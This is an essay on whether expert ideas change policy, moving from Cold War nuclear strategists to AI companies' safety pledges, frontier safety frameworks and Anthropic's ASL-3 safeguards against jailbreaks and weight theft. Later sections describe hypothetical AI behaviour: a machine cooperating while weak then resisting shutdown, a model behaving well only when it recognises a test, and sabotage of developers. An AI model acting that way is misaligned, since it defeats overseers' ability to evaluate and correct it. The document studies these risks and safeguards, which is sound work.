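In *Blind Oracles*, a history of the thinkers who advised American governments on war between 1945 and 1975, Kuklick doubts that their ideas did much to shape policy. He describes three overlapping circles: analysts at or near RAND, foreign-policy scholars around Harvard, and thinkers who reached high office, such as Kennan, Nitze and Kissinger. In his account, the men who made decisions cared least about scientific theories, and many of the other thinkers supplied, at best, a rationale for policies that leaders had adopted for political reasons.

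Kuklick opens with Walt Rostow, an MIT economist who became head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in late 1961. Rostow wrote a paper, "Basic National Security Policy", that was supposed to describe America's role in the world and guide decisions. McNamara's civilian strategists said it should be thrown away. Carl Kaysen, a White House official, called it "bean soup". Kaysen's superior, McGeorge Bundy, objected to the whole project because he thought no strategy existed apart from the decisions of the president and the people around him. Nitze had written NSC-68 in the same office, but the Korean War soon gave officials a reason to adopt it. Rostow's failure is weaker evidence about ideas in general, since his colleagues also thought the paper needed a lot of editing.

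RAND's experience in the 1950s fits Kuklick's argument better. According to *Blind Oracles*, a review of his book in Origins, the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a larger budget. The Vietnam War is harder to reconcile with his argument. Kuklick blames McNamara for treating the war as "an applied social science experiment", and Rostow for forcing his theory of modernisation onto a country it did not fit. If those theories helped produce bad decisions, they did more than justify decisions already made. Perhaps theorists had little influence as outside advisers and more once they held office.

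Richard Betts, who defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends", has a different doubt. His *Is Strategy an Illusion?* answers ten critiques of the practicability of strategy, but concludes that the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy are weak at best. One familiar obstacle is that organisations put their own routines ahead of the goals their leaders set. A president could therefore sincerely believe in a doctrine and still get a war plan that departs from it, as Kennedy largely did with SIOP-63. According to a summary in Classics of Strategy, the historian Hal Brands agrees that grand strategy is extremely difficult but considers the attempt essential.

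On the other side, Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a group of American experts played a key role in creating nuclear arms control. He reasons that leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so they based their expectations on abstract models that only specialists could build. Experts would presumably have less room to define a danger that officials had already seen many times.

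Ronald Krebs also thinks ideas have considerable power, although he and Edelstein criticised the ritual of writing strategy papers. In *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* (2015), he argues that a president can establish a dominant story when events have left the public without an agreed account of the world. To do so, the president has to tell people what happened, who caused it and what the country must now do, not just argue for a particular policy. Once a story dominates, opponents find it hard to make proposals that contradict it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush described a war against terrorism, and many leading Democrats then argued about when to invade Iraq and with which allies, but did not reject an invasion outright.

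Krebs also studied decades of newspaper editorials to see when the Cold War consensus was strongest. He found that it strengthened during the frustrating war in Korea and weakened after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Americans considered a success. He argues that when a war is going badly, critics find it safer to attack how the government is fighting than why. This is good evidence about public debate but weaker evidence about plans, because politicians may avoid a proposal for fear of voters while officials keep studying it in private.

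Marc Trachtenberg's *Strategic Thought in America* (1989) stands between the two sides. It treats the civilian strategists as working on a real problem. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, starting a nuclear war would have been close to suicide, yet the defence of Western Europe depended on an American threat to start one. Some strategists wanted to make both arsenals safe from surprise attack, so that neither country would feel pressure to strike first. Others looked for limited ways of using nuclear weapons. These aims conflicted, because the more stable the nuclear balance became, the less Moscow had to fear from the American threat. On this account, weapons and geography created the problem, and the strategists supplied much of the language in which officials discussed it. They never resolved the conflict, and by the mid-1960s they had few new answers.

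*Systemic pressures and domestic ideas* (Kitchen, 2010) notes that many structural realists, who explain policy entirely by power, give governments advice even though their theory leaves little room for advice to affect what governments do. When beliefs have overridden interests, these scholars tend to dismiss the case as a failure of rationality. Kitchen objects that this reasoning is circular because it counts only realist behaviour as rational.

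### The problem of proof

Kirss's *Does Grand Strategy Matter?* reviews four books on strategy and finds that they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Ionut Popescu, for example, argues that American presidents succeed more often when they adapt as they learn than when they follow a fixed design, and he counts Truman among the adapters. Kirss sees no obvious answer to what Truman would have done had he followed a fixed design, or whether the results would have differed. Domestic politics, the balance of power and military technology could also explain why a president succeeded.

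The idea itself is also hard to measure. Popescu relies heavily on strategy papers, which Kirss considers doubtful evidence because they often have little direct influence on plans or operations. Kirss notes that the National Security Strategy influences what the armed forces buy more than how they plan to fight. A researcher would therefore miss the strategy's influence by looking only at war plans and exaggerate it by looking only at purchases.

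In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane argue, by Kitchen's account, that researchers should first assume that factors other than ideas explain all the variation in policy between countries or over time, and credit an idea only when that explanation fails. Kirss adds that scholars should test the mechanisms supposed to connect a strategy with its results. A mechanism is a sequence of steps, each of which should leave evidence. Six such mechanisms could connect a risk narrative with safety planning, or explain why the connection fails.

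### Defining the problem

When an event occurs, someone usually has to decide what kind of problem it is, and that decision suggests a cause, a responsible office and a set of familiar remedies. Officials then gather information and compare options within that definition. Kitchen quotes Max Weber's railway metaphor, in which interests drive the train but ideas, like "switchmen", determine which track it takes.

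The American bombing of North Vietnam is an example. Kuklick argues that Kennedy's advisers drew the wrong lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. They believed that carefully increasing the pressure had made the Soviet Union back down, and they applied the same approach in Vietnam. In the planning of 1964 and 1965, the Joint Chiefs favoured a fast, heavy attack on a list of 94 targets. President Johnson's civilian advisers thought the problem was how to persuade Hanoi, and preferred bombing that increased slowly and left time for a reply.

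If a definition influences officials' decisions, the options in their files should change when the definition changes, even if the facts do not. Officials should collect different information, and their memoranda should no longer include choices that belong to the rejected definition. In the Vietnam case, a strong rival explanation is that Johnson also feared China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. That fear explains why he kept American aircraft away from the Chinese border. It explains less well why Washington stopped the bombing several times and sent messages to Hanoi during the pauses, steps that follow from a theory of persuasion.

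### Expert networks

Political scientists call some expert networks epistemic communities. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to useful knowledge about it. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a set of practices they want to apply to the problem. They can come from different disciplines, but a profession whose members disagree about causes would not qualify.

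Haas describes three stages by which experts gain influence. First, uncertainty makes leaders look for advice, particularly when they cannot estimate the consequences of their actions or when success depends on what other states do. The experts then interpret the problem and may tell leaders what their interests are. Finally, experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become part of routine administration. To detect this influence, the studies in the journal issue compared officials' beliefs and behaviour over time in one country, and also compared countries with and without active experts.

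The arms control community formed in the late 1950s among scientists, RAND analysts and academics around Harvard and MIT. Its members distinguished arms control from disarmament. They thought hostile states could keep their nuclear weapons and still cooperate to reduce the danger of war, for example by protecting their missiles so that neither side gained from striking first. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the reasoning in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). That year Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer from these circles, became Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

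The community concluded that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. But five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. Adler explains such changes as a kind of evolution in which political leaders select an idea, institutions retain it and it spreads to other countries. He also found that the community was a collection of factions united by opposition to common rivals.

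The Soviet change of position is consistent with learning, but Moscow also had reason to fear American technology. In 1969 the Senate had narrowly allowed Nixon's missile defence programme to continue, and a treaty was a way to limit it. Politics had also affected the American side. In September 1967 McNamara announced a small defence system in the same speech in which he argued against a large one. An increase in the number of experts in office shows only that they had access. The best evidence for their influence would be Soviet internal papers that used their reasoning before the Americans had anything to trade.

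Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who planned the postwar economy, and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from intense political conflict. Adler and Haas (1992) say in the issue's conclusion, translated as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, that new forms of cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices experts have devised. A later example comes from *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on how a network of scientists and strategists supported programmes for nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of these programmes eventually faltered.

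### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how health and transport proposals reached the top of the agenda in Washington. He describes three streams that mostly run separately. In one, officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. In another, specialists develop proposals and try to make them familiar, sometimes for years. The third is politics, including elections and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change lets an advocate join the three streams before attention moves on.

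The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued over oil spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing on a comprehensive law, and tanker safety advocates had called for double hulls or double bottoms for about as long. In August 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which increased shipowners' liability and required double hulls on new tankers. The spill made the old objections to an existing proposal harder to defend.

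Researchers can recognise a policy window by the order of events. The proposal exists before the shock, it is adopted within months or a year or two afterwards, and the details of the adopted policy match the old proposal more closely than they match the shock. NSC-68 and the Korean War fit this sequence. Researchers should also study shocks that changed nothing and proposals that no shock followed. Without those cases, almost any reform looks like the product of a window, because advocates can nearly always cite a recent disaster.

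### Rules and bodies that outlast the idea

Goldstein and Keohane describe three ways in which ideas affect policy. An idea can serve as a road map when people are unsure which action will get them what they want. It can help them settle on one agreement when several would benefit everyone. It can also become part of a rule or organisation that keeps affecting decisions after the idea's original supporters have left. They therefore claim that an idea can have effects even when nobody believes it. This could happen if a believer wrote the rule and later officials apply it because it is their job. Kitchen dislikes their definition of ideas as beliefs because it makes explaining how people use ideas as weapons in policy debates harder.

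The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission is a good historical example of the link between ideas and practice. After the First World War, it supervised Britain, France and other powers as they governed former German colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire as mandates, which they had to administer and could not simply annex. The commission's members were mostly former diplomats and colonial officials, and they were not especially liberal. Susan Pedersen, whose history Kirss reviews, argues that they nevertheless weakened the legitimacy of empire by reading the mandate rules strictly, which gave critics of colonial government a standard to apply.

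Evidence for this explanation would include an official citing a founding text against the wishes of the governments that agreed to it, and budgets and legal powers that outlast the founders' departure. Kirss doubts that Pedersen has isolated the commission's effect. Colonialism might have lost legitimacy anyway through the League's wider principles or the campaigns of private organisations such as the Anti-Slavery Society. But without the mandates, the imperial powers might simply have annexed the territories.

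### Public commitments

A leader may endorse a principle because it is popular or demands nothing at the time. Later, critics quote the endorsement and accuse the leader of hypocrisy. If the leader cares about the audience's opinion, following the principle may become less painful than breaking it. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig calls the use of arguments based on shared principles to serve one's own interests "rhetorical action". The mechanism can work without anyone changing their mind about what they want.

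His example is the European Union's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe. During the Cold War, the European Community's leaders had described it as a project for all of democratic Europe. After 1989, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia asked to join. Several member governments feared that new members would compete for farm and regional subsidies, and in 1991 President Mitterrand of France said that membership could take decades. The applicants and their supporters inside the Community repeatedly cited its principles. Opponents could not openly reject these without damaging their standing, so they delayed. In 1993 the member states agreed in principle to admit the applicants, and eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

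Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova think ordinary interests explain most of the EU's eastward enlargement. Existing members expected long-term gains from trade and stability, and the newcomers' economies were too small to impose large costs. To separate the explanations, researchers need to look at governments that expected to lose. If these governments kept opposing a policy in private papers while their public objections became weaker or more procedural, the commitment probably constrained them. If their estimates of the costs fell before they gave way, interests are the simpler explanation.

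### Decoupling

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), explain why organisations decouple policy from practice. Outsiders expect a respectable school, hospital or company to have certain offices and procedures. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When the official procedures conflict with daily needs, managers keep the formal structure, let staff work as before and avoid close inspection that would expose the difference. Everyone involved may act in good faith, since each person can assume that somebody else is making the system work.

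Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) applies similar reasoning to plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". One example is the contingency plan of Alyeska, the oil company consortium that ran the Alaskan terminal where the *Exxon Valdez* had loaded. Under the plan, equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. The response barge was out of service when the ship ran aground, and it arrived more than twelve hours later. A working barge would have helped, but Clarke's more fundamental objection is that the planners applied their experience of small spills to a different kind of disaster. Nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a large spill in open water.

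Clarke makes a similar criticism of American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war. The plans drew on experience with hurricanes and other natural disasters, and they reassured the public and regulators that experts had the danger under control. Decoupling a plan from the work differs from underfunding it. An organisation that takes a plan seriously but lacks money will usually ask for more, run exercises and report what failed. When managers have decoupled the plan, it may grow longer while nobody tests its central assumption, and the staff who would have to carry it out may barely know it.

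### Where the mechanisms predict different things

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same case. For example, different advocates may define a problem, wait for a disaster and then create an agency. But the mechanisms lead to different expectations at some points, and evidence is most useful there.

For the first year or two after a shock, a policy window and a durable institution look alike because both bring new money and staff. If there is only a policy window, spending should fall once attention moves elsewhere. A body with legal powers, experienced staff and outside supporters should keep more of its budget, especially under a government that did not create it. Defence spending after the Korean War fell only part of the way back to its prewar level, which partly fits both patterns, although the continuing Soviet threat may also have kept it high.

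Publicity should weaken the influence of expert networks and strengthen that of public commitments. Ikenberry's findings suggest that experts have most influence on technical questions away from political conflict, while critics can hold a leader to a promise only if an audience knows about it. If a safety measure advances while few people are watching and stalls once it becomes a party issue, experts are the more likely cause. If it stalls in private and advances whenever critics draw attention to it, the promise is probably the stronger influence. Another test is whether the measure weakens when a few experts leave office, as it should if it depends on them.

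Public commitments and decoupling can both begin with a leader's insincere promise. Schimmelfennig's argument suggests that criticism will move practice towards the promise, while Meyer and Rowan expect practice to stay where it was. Which happens depends largely on whether outsiders can see the practice. They could easily see whether Poland had joined the European Union, but few people outside Alyeska could tell whether its barge was ready. Inspections and published results should therefore make it harder to decouple promises from practice. An organisation that mainly wants legitimacy has a reason to resist these checks, or to offer evidence that is easy to produce but reveals little about its work.

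It is harder to distinguish any of these mechanisms from what Kuklick suspects happens, which is that leaders simply pick the theory that suits them. A sponsor closely following advice it liked is weak evidence against Kuklick. Cases in which a sponsor did what its advisers recommended despite not wanting to are more useful. The Air Force's treatment of RAND in the 1950s suggests that such cases were uncommon. Even the bomber-base study did not recommend that the Air Force give up any weapons.

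## From company charters to release thresholds, 2014 to 2025

The nuclear strategists in Kuklick's history mostly advised officials who had other concerns. In AI, several people who feared losing control of intelligent machines founded or financed the companies that build them. Between 2014 and 2025, these companies moved from statements of principle to written rules that tied safeguards to test results. Their most exact rules covered people misusing AI, while their plans for machines that escape control were much vaguer.

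### A book, some grants and a new laboratory

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves. He thought high intelligence was compatible with almost any goal, so a capable machine might not care about human welfare. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to keep running, to resist changes to that goal and to acquire resources. The machine might therefore cooperate while it was weak and stop once nobody could switch it off. Bostrom also feared that a race between developers would favour whoever spent least on safety.

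The book was not binding on anyone, and some AI researchers already had the fear it described before it was published. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind, called AI the greatest risk of the century in a 2011 interview. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never publicly named the board's members.

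Bostrom's influence on OpenAI is easier to trace. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended Bostrom's book in a blog post about machine intelligence. He also wrote that year that a superhuman machine might wipe people out, without malice, while pursuing some other goal. The passage appears in a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. When Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, a founder had therefore already used the narrative in writing. But the narrative was also useful to Altman. By the New Yorker's account, he won Musk's support by arguing that Google should not be the company to build such a machine, and programmers took large pay cuts to join a laboratory with a noble purpose.

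The first sizeable research grants came in the same year. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects, and the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy research under Bostrom. The grants did not require any company to use the results. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, recast part of the worry about AI as engineering tasks, such as training a cleaning robot not to knock over a vase in order to finish sooner. This gave researchers who doubted Bostrom's argument a reason to work on safety.

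### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

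To apply this promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to judge a rival's values and attention to safety, then estimate its chance of success, probably without seeing its unpublished work. They left the details to case-by-case agreements, and the rival could refuse their help. Keeping the promise would have meant giving up the race the company was founded to win, but only its leaders could decide when the promise applied.

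The following year, Microsoft was preparing to invest $1 billion in the company. According to a New Yorker account quoted by thezvi, Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. The account says that in June 2019 Amodei discovered that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, so his recollections call for some caution. If the provision was as he describes, OpenAI had given an investor a veto over one obvious way of keeping its promise.

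The clause gave Amodei a standard to hold OpenAI to, as Schimmelfennig's account of public commitments would predict, but it did not make the company comply. Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic.

In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside for another project as evidence that OpenAI had arranged its incentives well. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined, and there is no public sign that the board thought it was applying the Charter. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in them of stepping aside. They refer instead to working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The 2018 Charter was still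 on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or just stopped mentioning it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had also written in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less research. It quoted this sentence in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, often fluently. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth that size and held back the larger ones, citing the risk of fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

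OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger models with outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that people could adapt GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity. Two graduate students at Brown University reproduced the largest model with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online in August, before OpenAI released its own.

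The policy bound only OpenAI, for nine months, and the company lost little revenue by it because it had no product to sell at the time. It did change a procedure, and OpenAI's announcement connected the change to its Charter. But the danger was misuse, and nobody claimed that GPT-2 might escape control. OpenAI continued to restrict access to its models. In 2020 it offered the next one, GPT-3, only through an online service, where it could cut off abusive users and charge the others, so restricting access now served both safety and revenue.

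### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, act as people intend. The company said that failure could lead to human extinction, and it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Because computing power is a laboratory's scarcest resource, this was a much more serious commitment than a statement of concern.

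The promise was also ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of the chips' work every year for four years, or a fifth of one year's work spread over the whole period. If the chips OpenAI had secured by that month could do 100 units of work a year, the team would get 80 units in total under the first reading and 20 under the second. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members which they would get. The company could even have given them 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

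Six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but these people said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted with the board to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

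Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. Because the company was buying chips quickly, 2 percent of its computing power in 2024 could have been a larger share of what it had secured by July 2023. But Kahn's sources used the July 2023 total and still said the team's share fell far short of the pledge.

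Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Some of the missing computing power may have gone to safety research elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI has published no figures showing this.

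The narrative did lead to the creation of a team, which completed some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But the budget is a clear example of decoupling. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A pledge can keep worried researchers at a company for a while even if the company never fulfills it, which gives managers a reason to make pledges that are hard to measure.

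### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's set of written rules linking capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Its writers start with a scenario, such as a few people with little training releasing a deadly virus, and trace the steps that lead to harm. The attackers would need to obtain the virus, grow it, keep it stable and spread it. The writers ask where novices usually fail and whether a model could help them past that point.

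Next, the company chooses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. Testers cannot ask someone to make a weapon, so they use evaluations that resemble parts of the task, such as written plans or laboratory troubleshooting questions. They usually test a version of the model without its refusals, because a thief or a clever user might remove them. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes too close for the testers to rule it out, the company must have the corresponding safeguards ready. Some safeguards restrict what users can get from the model, and others protect the weights, the file of numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Finally, someone must decide whether the results meet the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

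In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explains that this arrangement is attractive because people who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming soon can still agree on what a company should do if one appears. A sceptic gives up little by accepting the rule because he expects the condition never to be met.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Staff at ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models and is now called METR, had helped develop the approach. The policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Fortune (2025) describes it as loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels. Each biosafety level requires stricter equipment and routines than the one below, from level 1 for harmless microbes to level 4 for viruses such as Ebola.

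The comparison with biological laboratories holds for the basic idea that precautions should rise with the danger, but it is weaker on measurement and supervision. A biologist generally knows how dangerous a virus is before choosing the laboratory, whereas an AI company must train a model to find out what it can do. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and admit its inspectors, but in 2023 AI companies did not have to do either.

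OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies promised to test again whenever effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grew by a set factor. The table gives the first version of each company's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
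| Published | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Main dangers | Catastrophic misuse; models acting autonomously | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biology; cyberattacks; autonomy; automated AI research |
| Growth in effective compute before new tests | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold (an aim) |
| Rule | Pause training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | Release only at "medium" risk or below, after safeguards | Draw up a response when a model nears a critical level |
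| Who decides | Management, which shares results with the board | Management, on an advisory group's recommendation; the board can overrule it | Not specified |

Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit in Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris the following February. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The text included no penalty for breaking these promises.

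Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The timing suggests that the companies were acting on their public promise more than on any new opinion about the danger. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. Some signatories missed the deadline and faced no formal consequence.

### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

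For almost two years, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, its baseline. It required the next level, ASL-3, for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025.

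Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was well below the threshold but did better than earlier models on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that a successor might soon cross the threshold, so it decided to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to learn from operating them.

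Then it tested Opus 4. In the trial closest to the scenario, participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use Claude without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

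The internet group scored an average of 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, according to the online primer *Claude 4*. The uplift, which is the second score divided by the first, was about 2.5. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, it was 1.7. Anthropic had considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable, so Opus 4 passed on this measure, but the company judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

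With so few participants, this was a sensible reading. Both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true scores were 38 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, the uplift would be only 1.3. If they were 12 and 76 percent, it would be 6.3. These are extreme cases, but the trial could not reliably show whether the uplift was above or below 2.8. The ratio also depends heavily on how well people do without the model. A perfect plan gives an uplift of only 4 if the control group scores 25 percent, but 10 if it scores 10 percent.

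Other evidence was also mixed. Outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, according to a company finding quoted in The Stack. But the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and it could not reliably do some short computational biology tasks. In an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked whether such evaluations measure an amateur's ability to develop a bioweapon. A written plan leaves out the practical laboratory skills an attacker would need.

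Anthropic's policy required the higher standard unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The new safeguards fell into two groups. For the first, meant to limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous content. The company wrote a list of forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each type and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

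Their main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past all of a model's defences. Experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and a single leaked fact, such as the formula for sarin, would matter much less. The company therefore paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, checked conversations afterwards for harmful ones that had got through, and prepared to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. It could exempt vetted organisations that needed the blocked information for legitimate work.

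The other safeguards protected the weights and included more than a hundred new security controls at Anthropic. To access the weights, an employee needed a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the files are very large, a tight enough limit would slow a theft so much that security staff could notice it. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent.

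Anthropic did not intend these measures to stop attacks by the most capable states, or by insiders who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the company had narrowed its policy on insiders only about a week before it announced that it met the standard.

Even so, this is the best evidence before 2026 that a risk narrative changed a company's practice. Anthropic published the threshold in advance, cited it when making the decision, and added new staff routines and technical controls. Security for the weights also protects a valuable trade secret, so the company might have paid for much of it anyway. The classifiers are harder to explain by self-interest, although the company also had an interest in avoiding a scandal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports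 that, in tests, an earlier version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but raised the cost of running the model by almost 24 percent and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic said it had reduced this burden before launch. It was still applying ASL-3 to its most capable models at the end of the year.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software for a user. It treated the system as having high capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

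### Why misuse received more exact thresholds

Both companies traced their origins partly to a fear of losing control of machines, but their first precautionary safeguards of this kind were meant to stop people from making weapons. This was partly because misuse is easier to measure. A tester can give a model to one group, withhold it from another and compare their work, and biosecurity specialists already know which steps amateurs fail at. Cybersecurity has ready-made contests in which a program either breaks into a test system or fails. Google DeepMind could therefore set one of its first cyber thresholds at a model that lets an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.

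Even these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "severe", which someone has to interpret. Anthropic was detailed about biology but had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when it released Opus 4, having said only that it would monitor and investigate them. Misuse generally received more exact treatment, but each company chose which risks to define precisely.

Loss of control depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A model that could sabotage its developers might never do so, and one that intended to might behave well whenever it recognised a test. There is also no usual rate of machine-caused catastrophes to use as a comparison. Companies have therefore relied on measures of ability instead. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A model that met it would make recursive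 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, more plausible, but would not show whether the resulting systems would obey anyone.

For models beyond this point, Anthropic (2025) proposed replacing a single pass mark with a written argument. It practised on Opus 4, which had not crossed the threshold, and published a pilot report on sabotage risk that October. Its staff gave reasons to think that harmful actions by the model would not lead to a catastrophe. METR and an internal team that looks for weaknesses in such arguments reviewed the draft, and Anthropic published both reviews. A written argument can include more kinds of evidence than a score, but it relies more on the reader's judgement, and a company under pressure may find it easier to accept a moderately good argument than a failed test.

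Commercial interest probably mattered too. Safeguards against misuse mostly restrict customers, and only a few of them seriously, whereas safeguards against loss of control could require the company's own researchers to limit how they use their best model or stop training its successor. Companies probably find it easier to write strict rules for others than for themselves, but the available documents do not show how much weight managers gave to this.

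### Companies as their own judges

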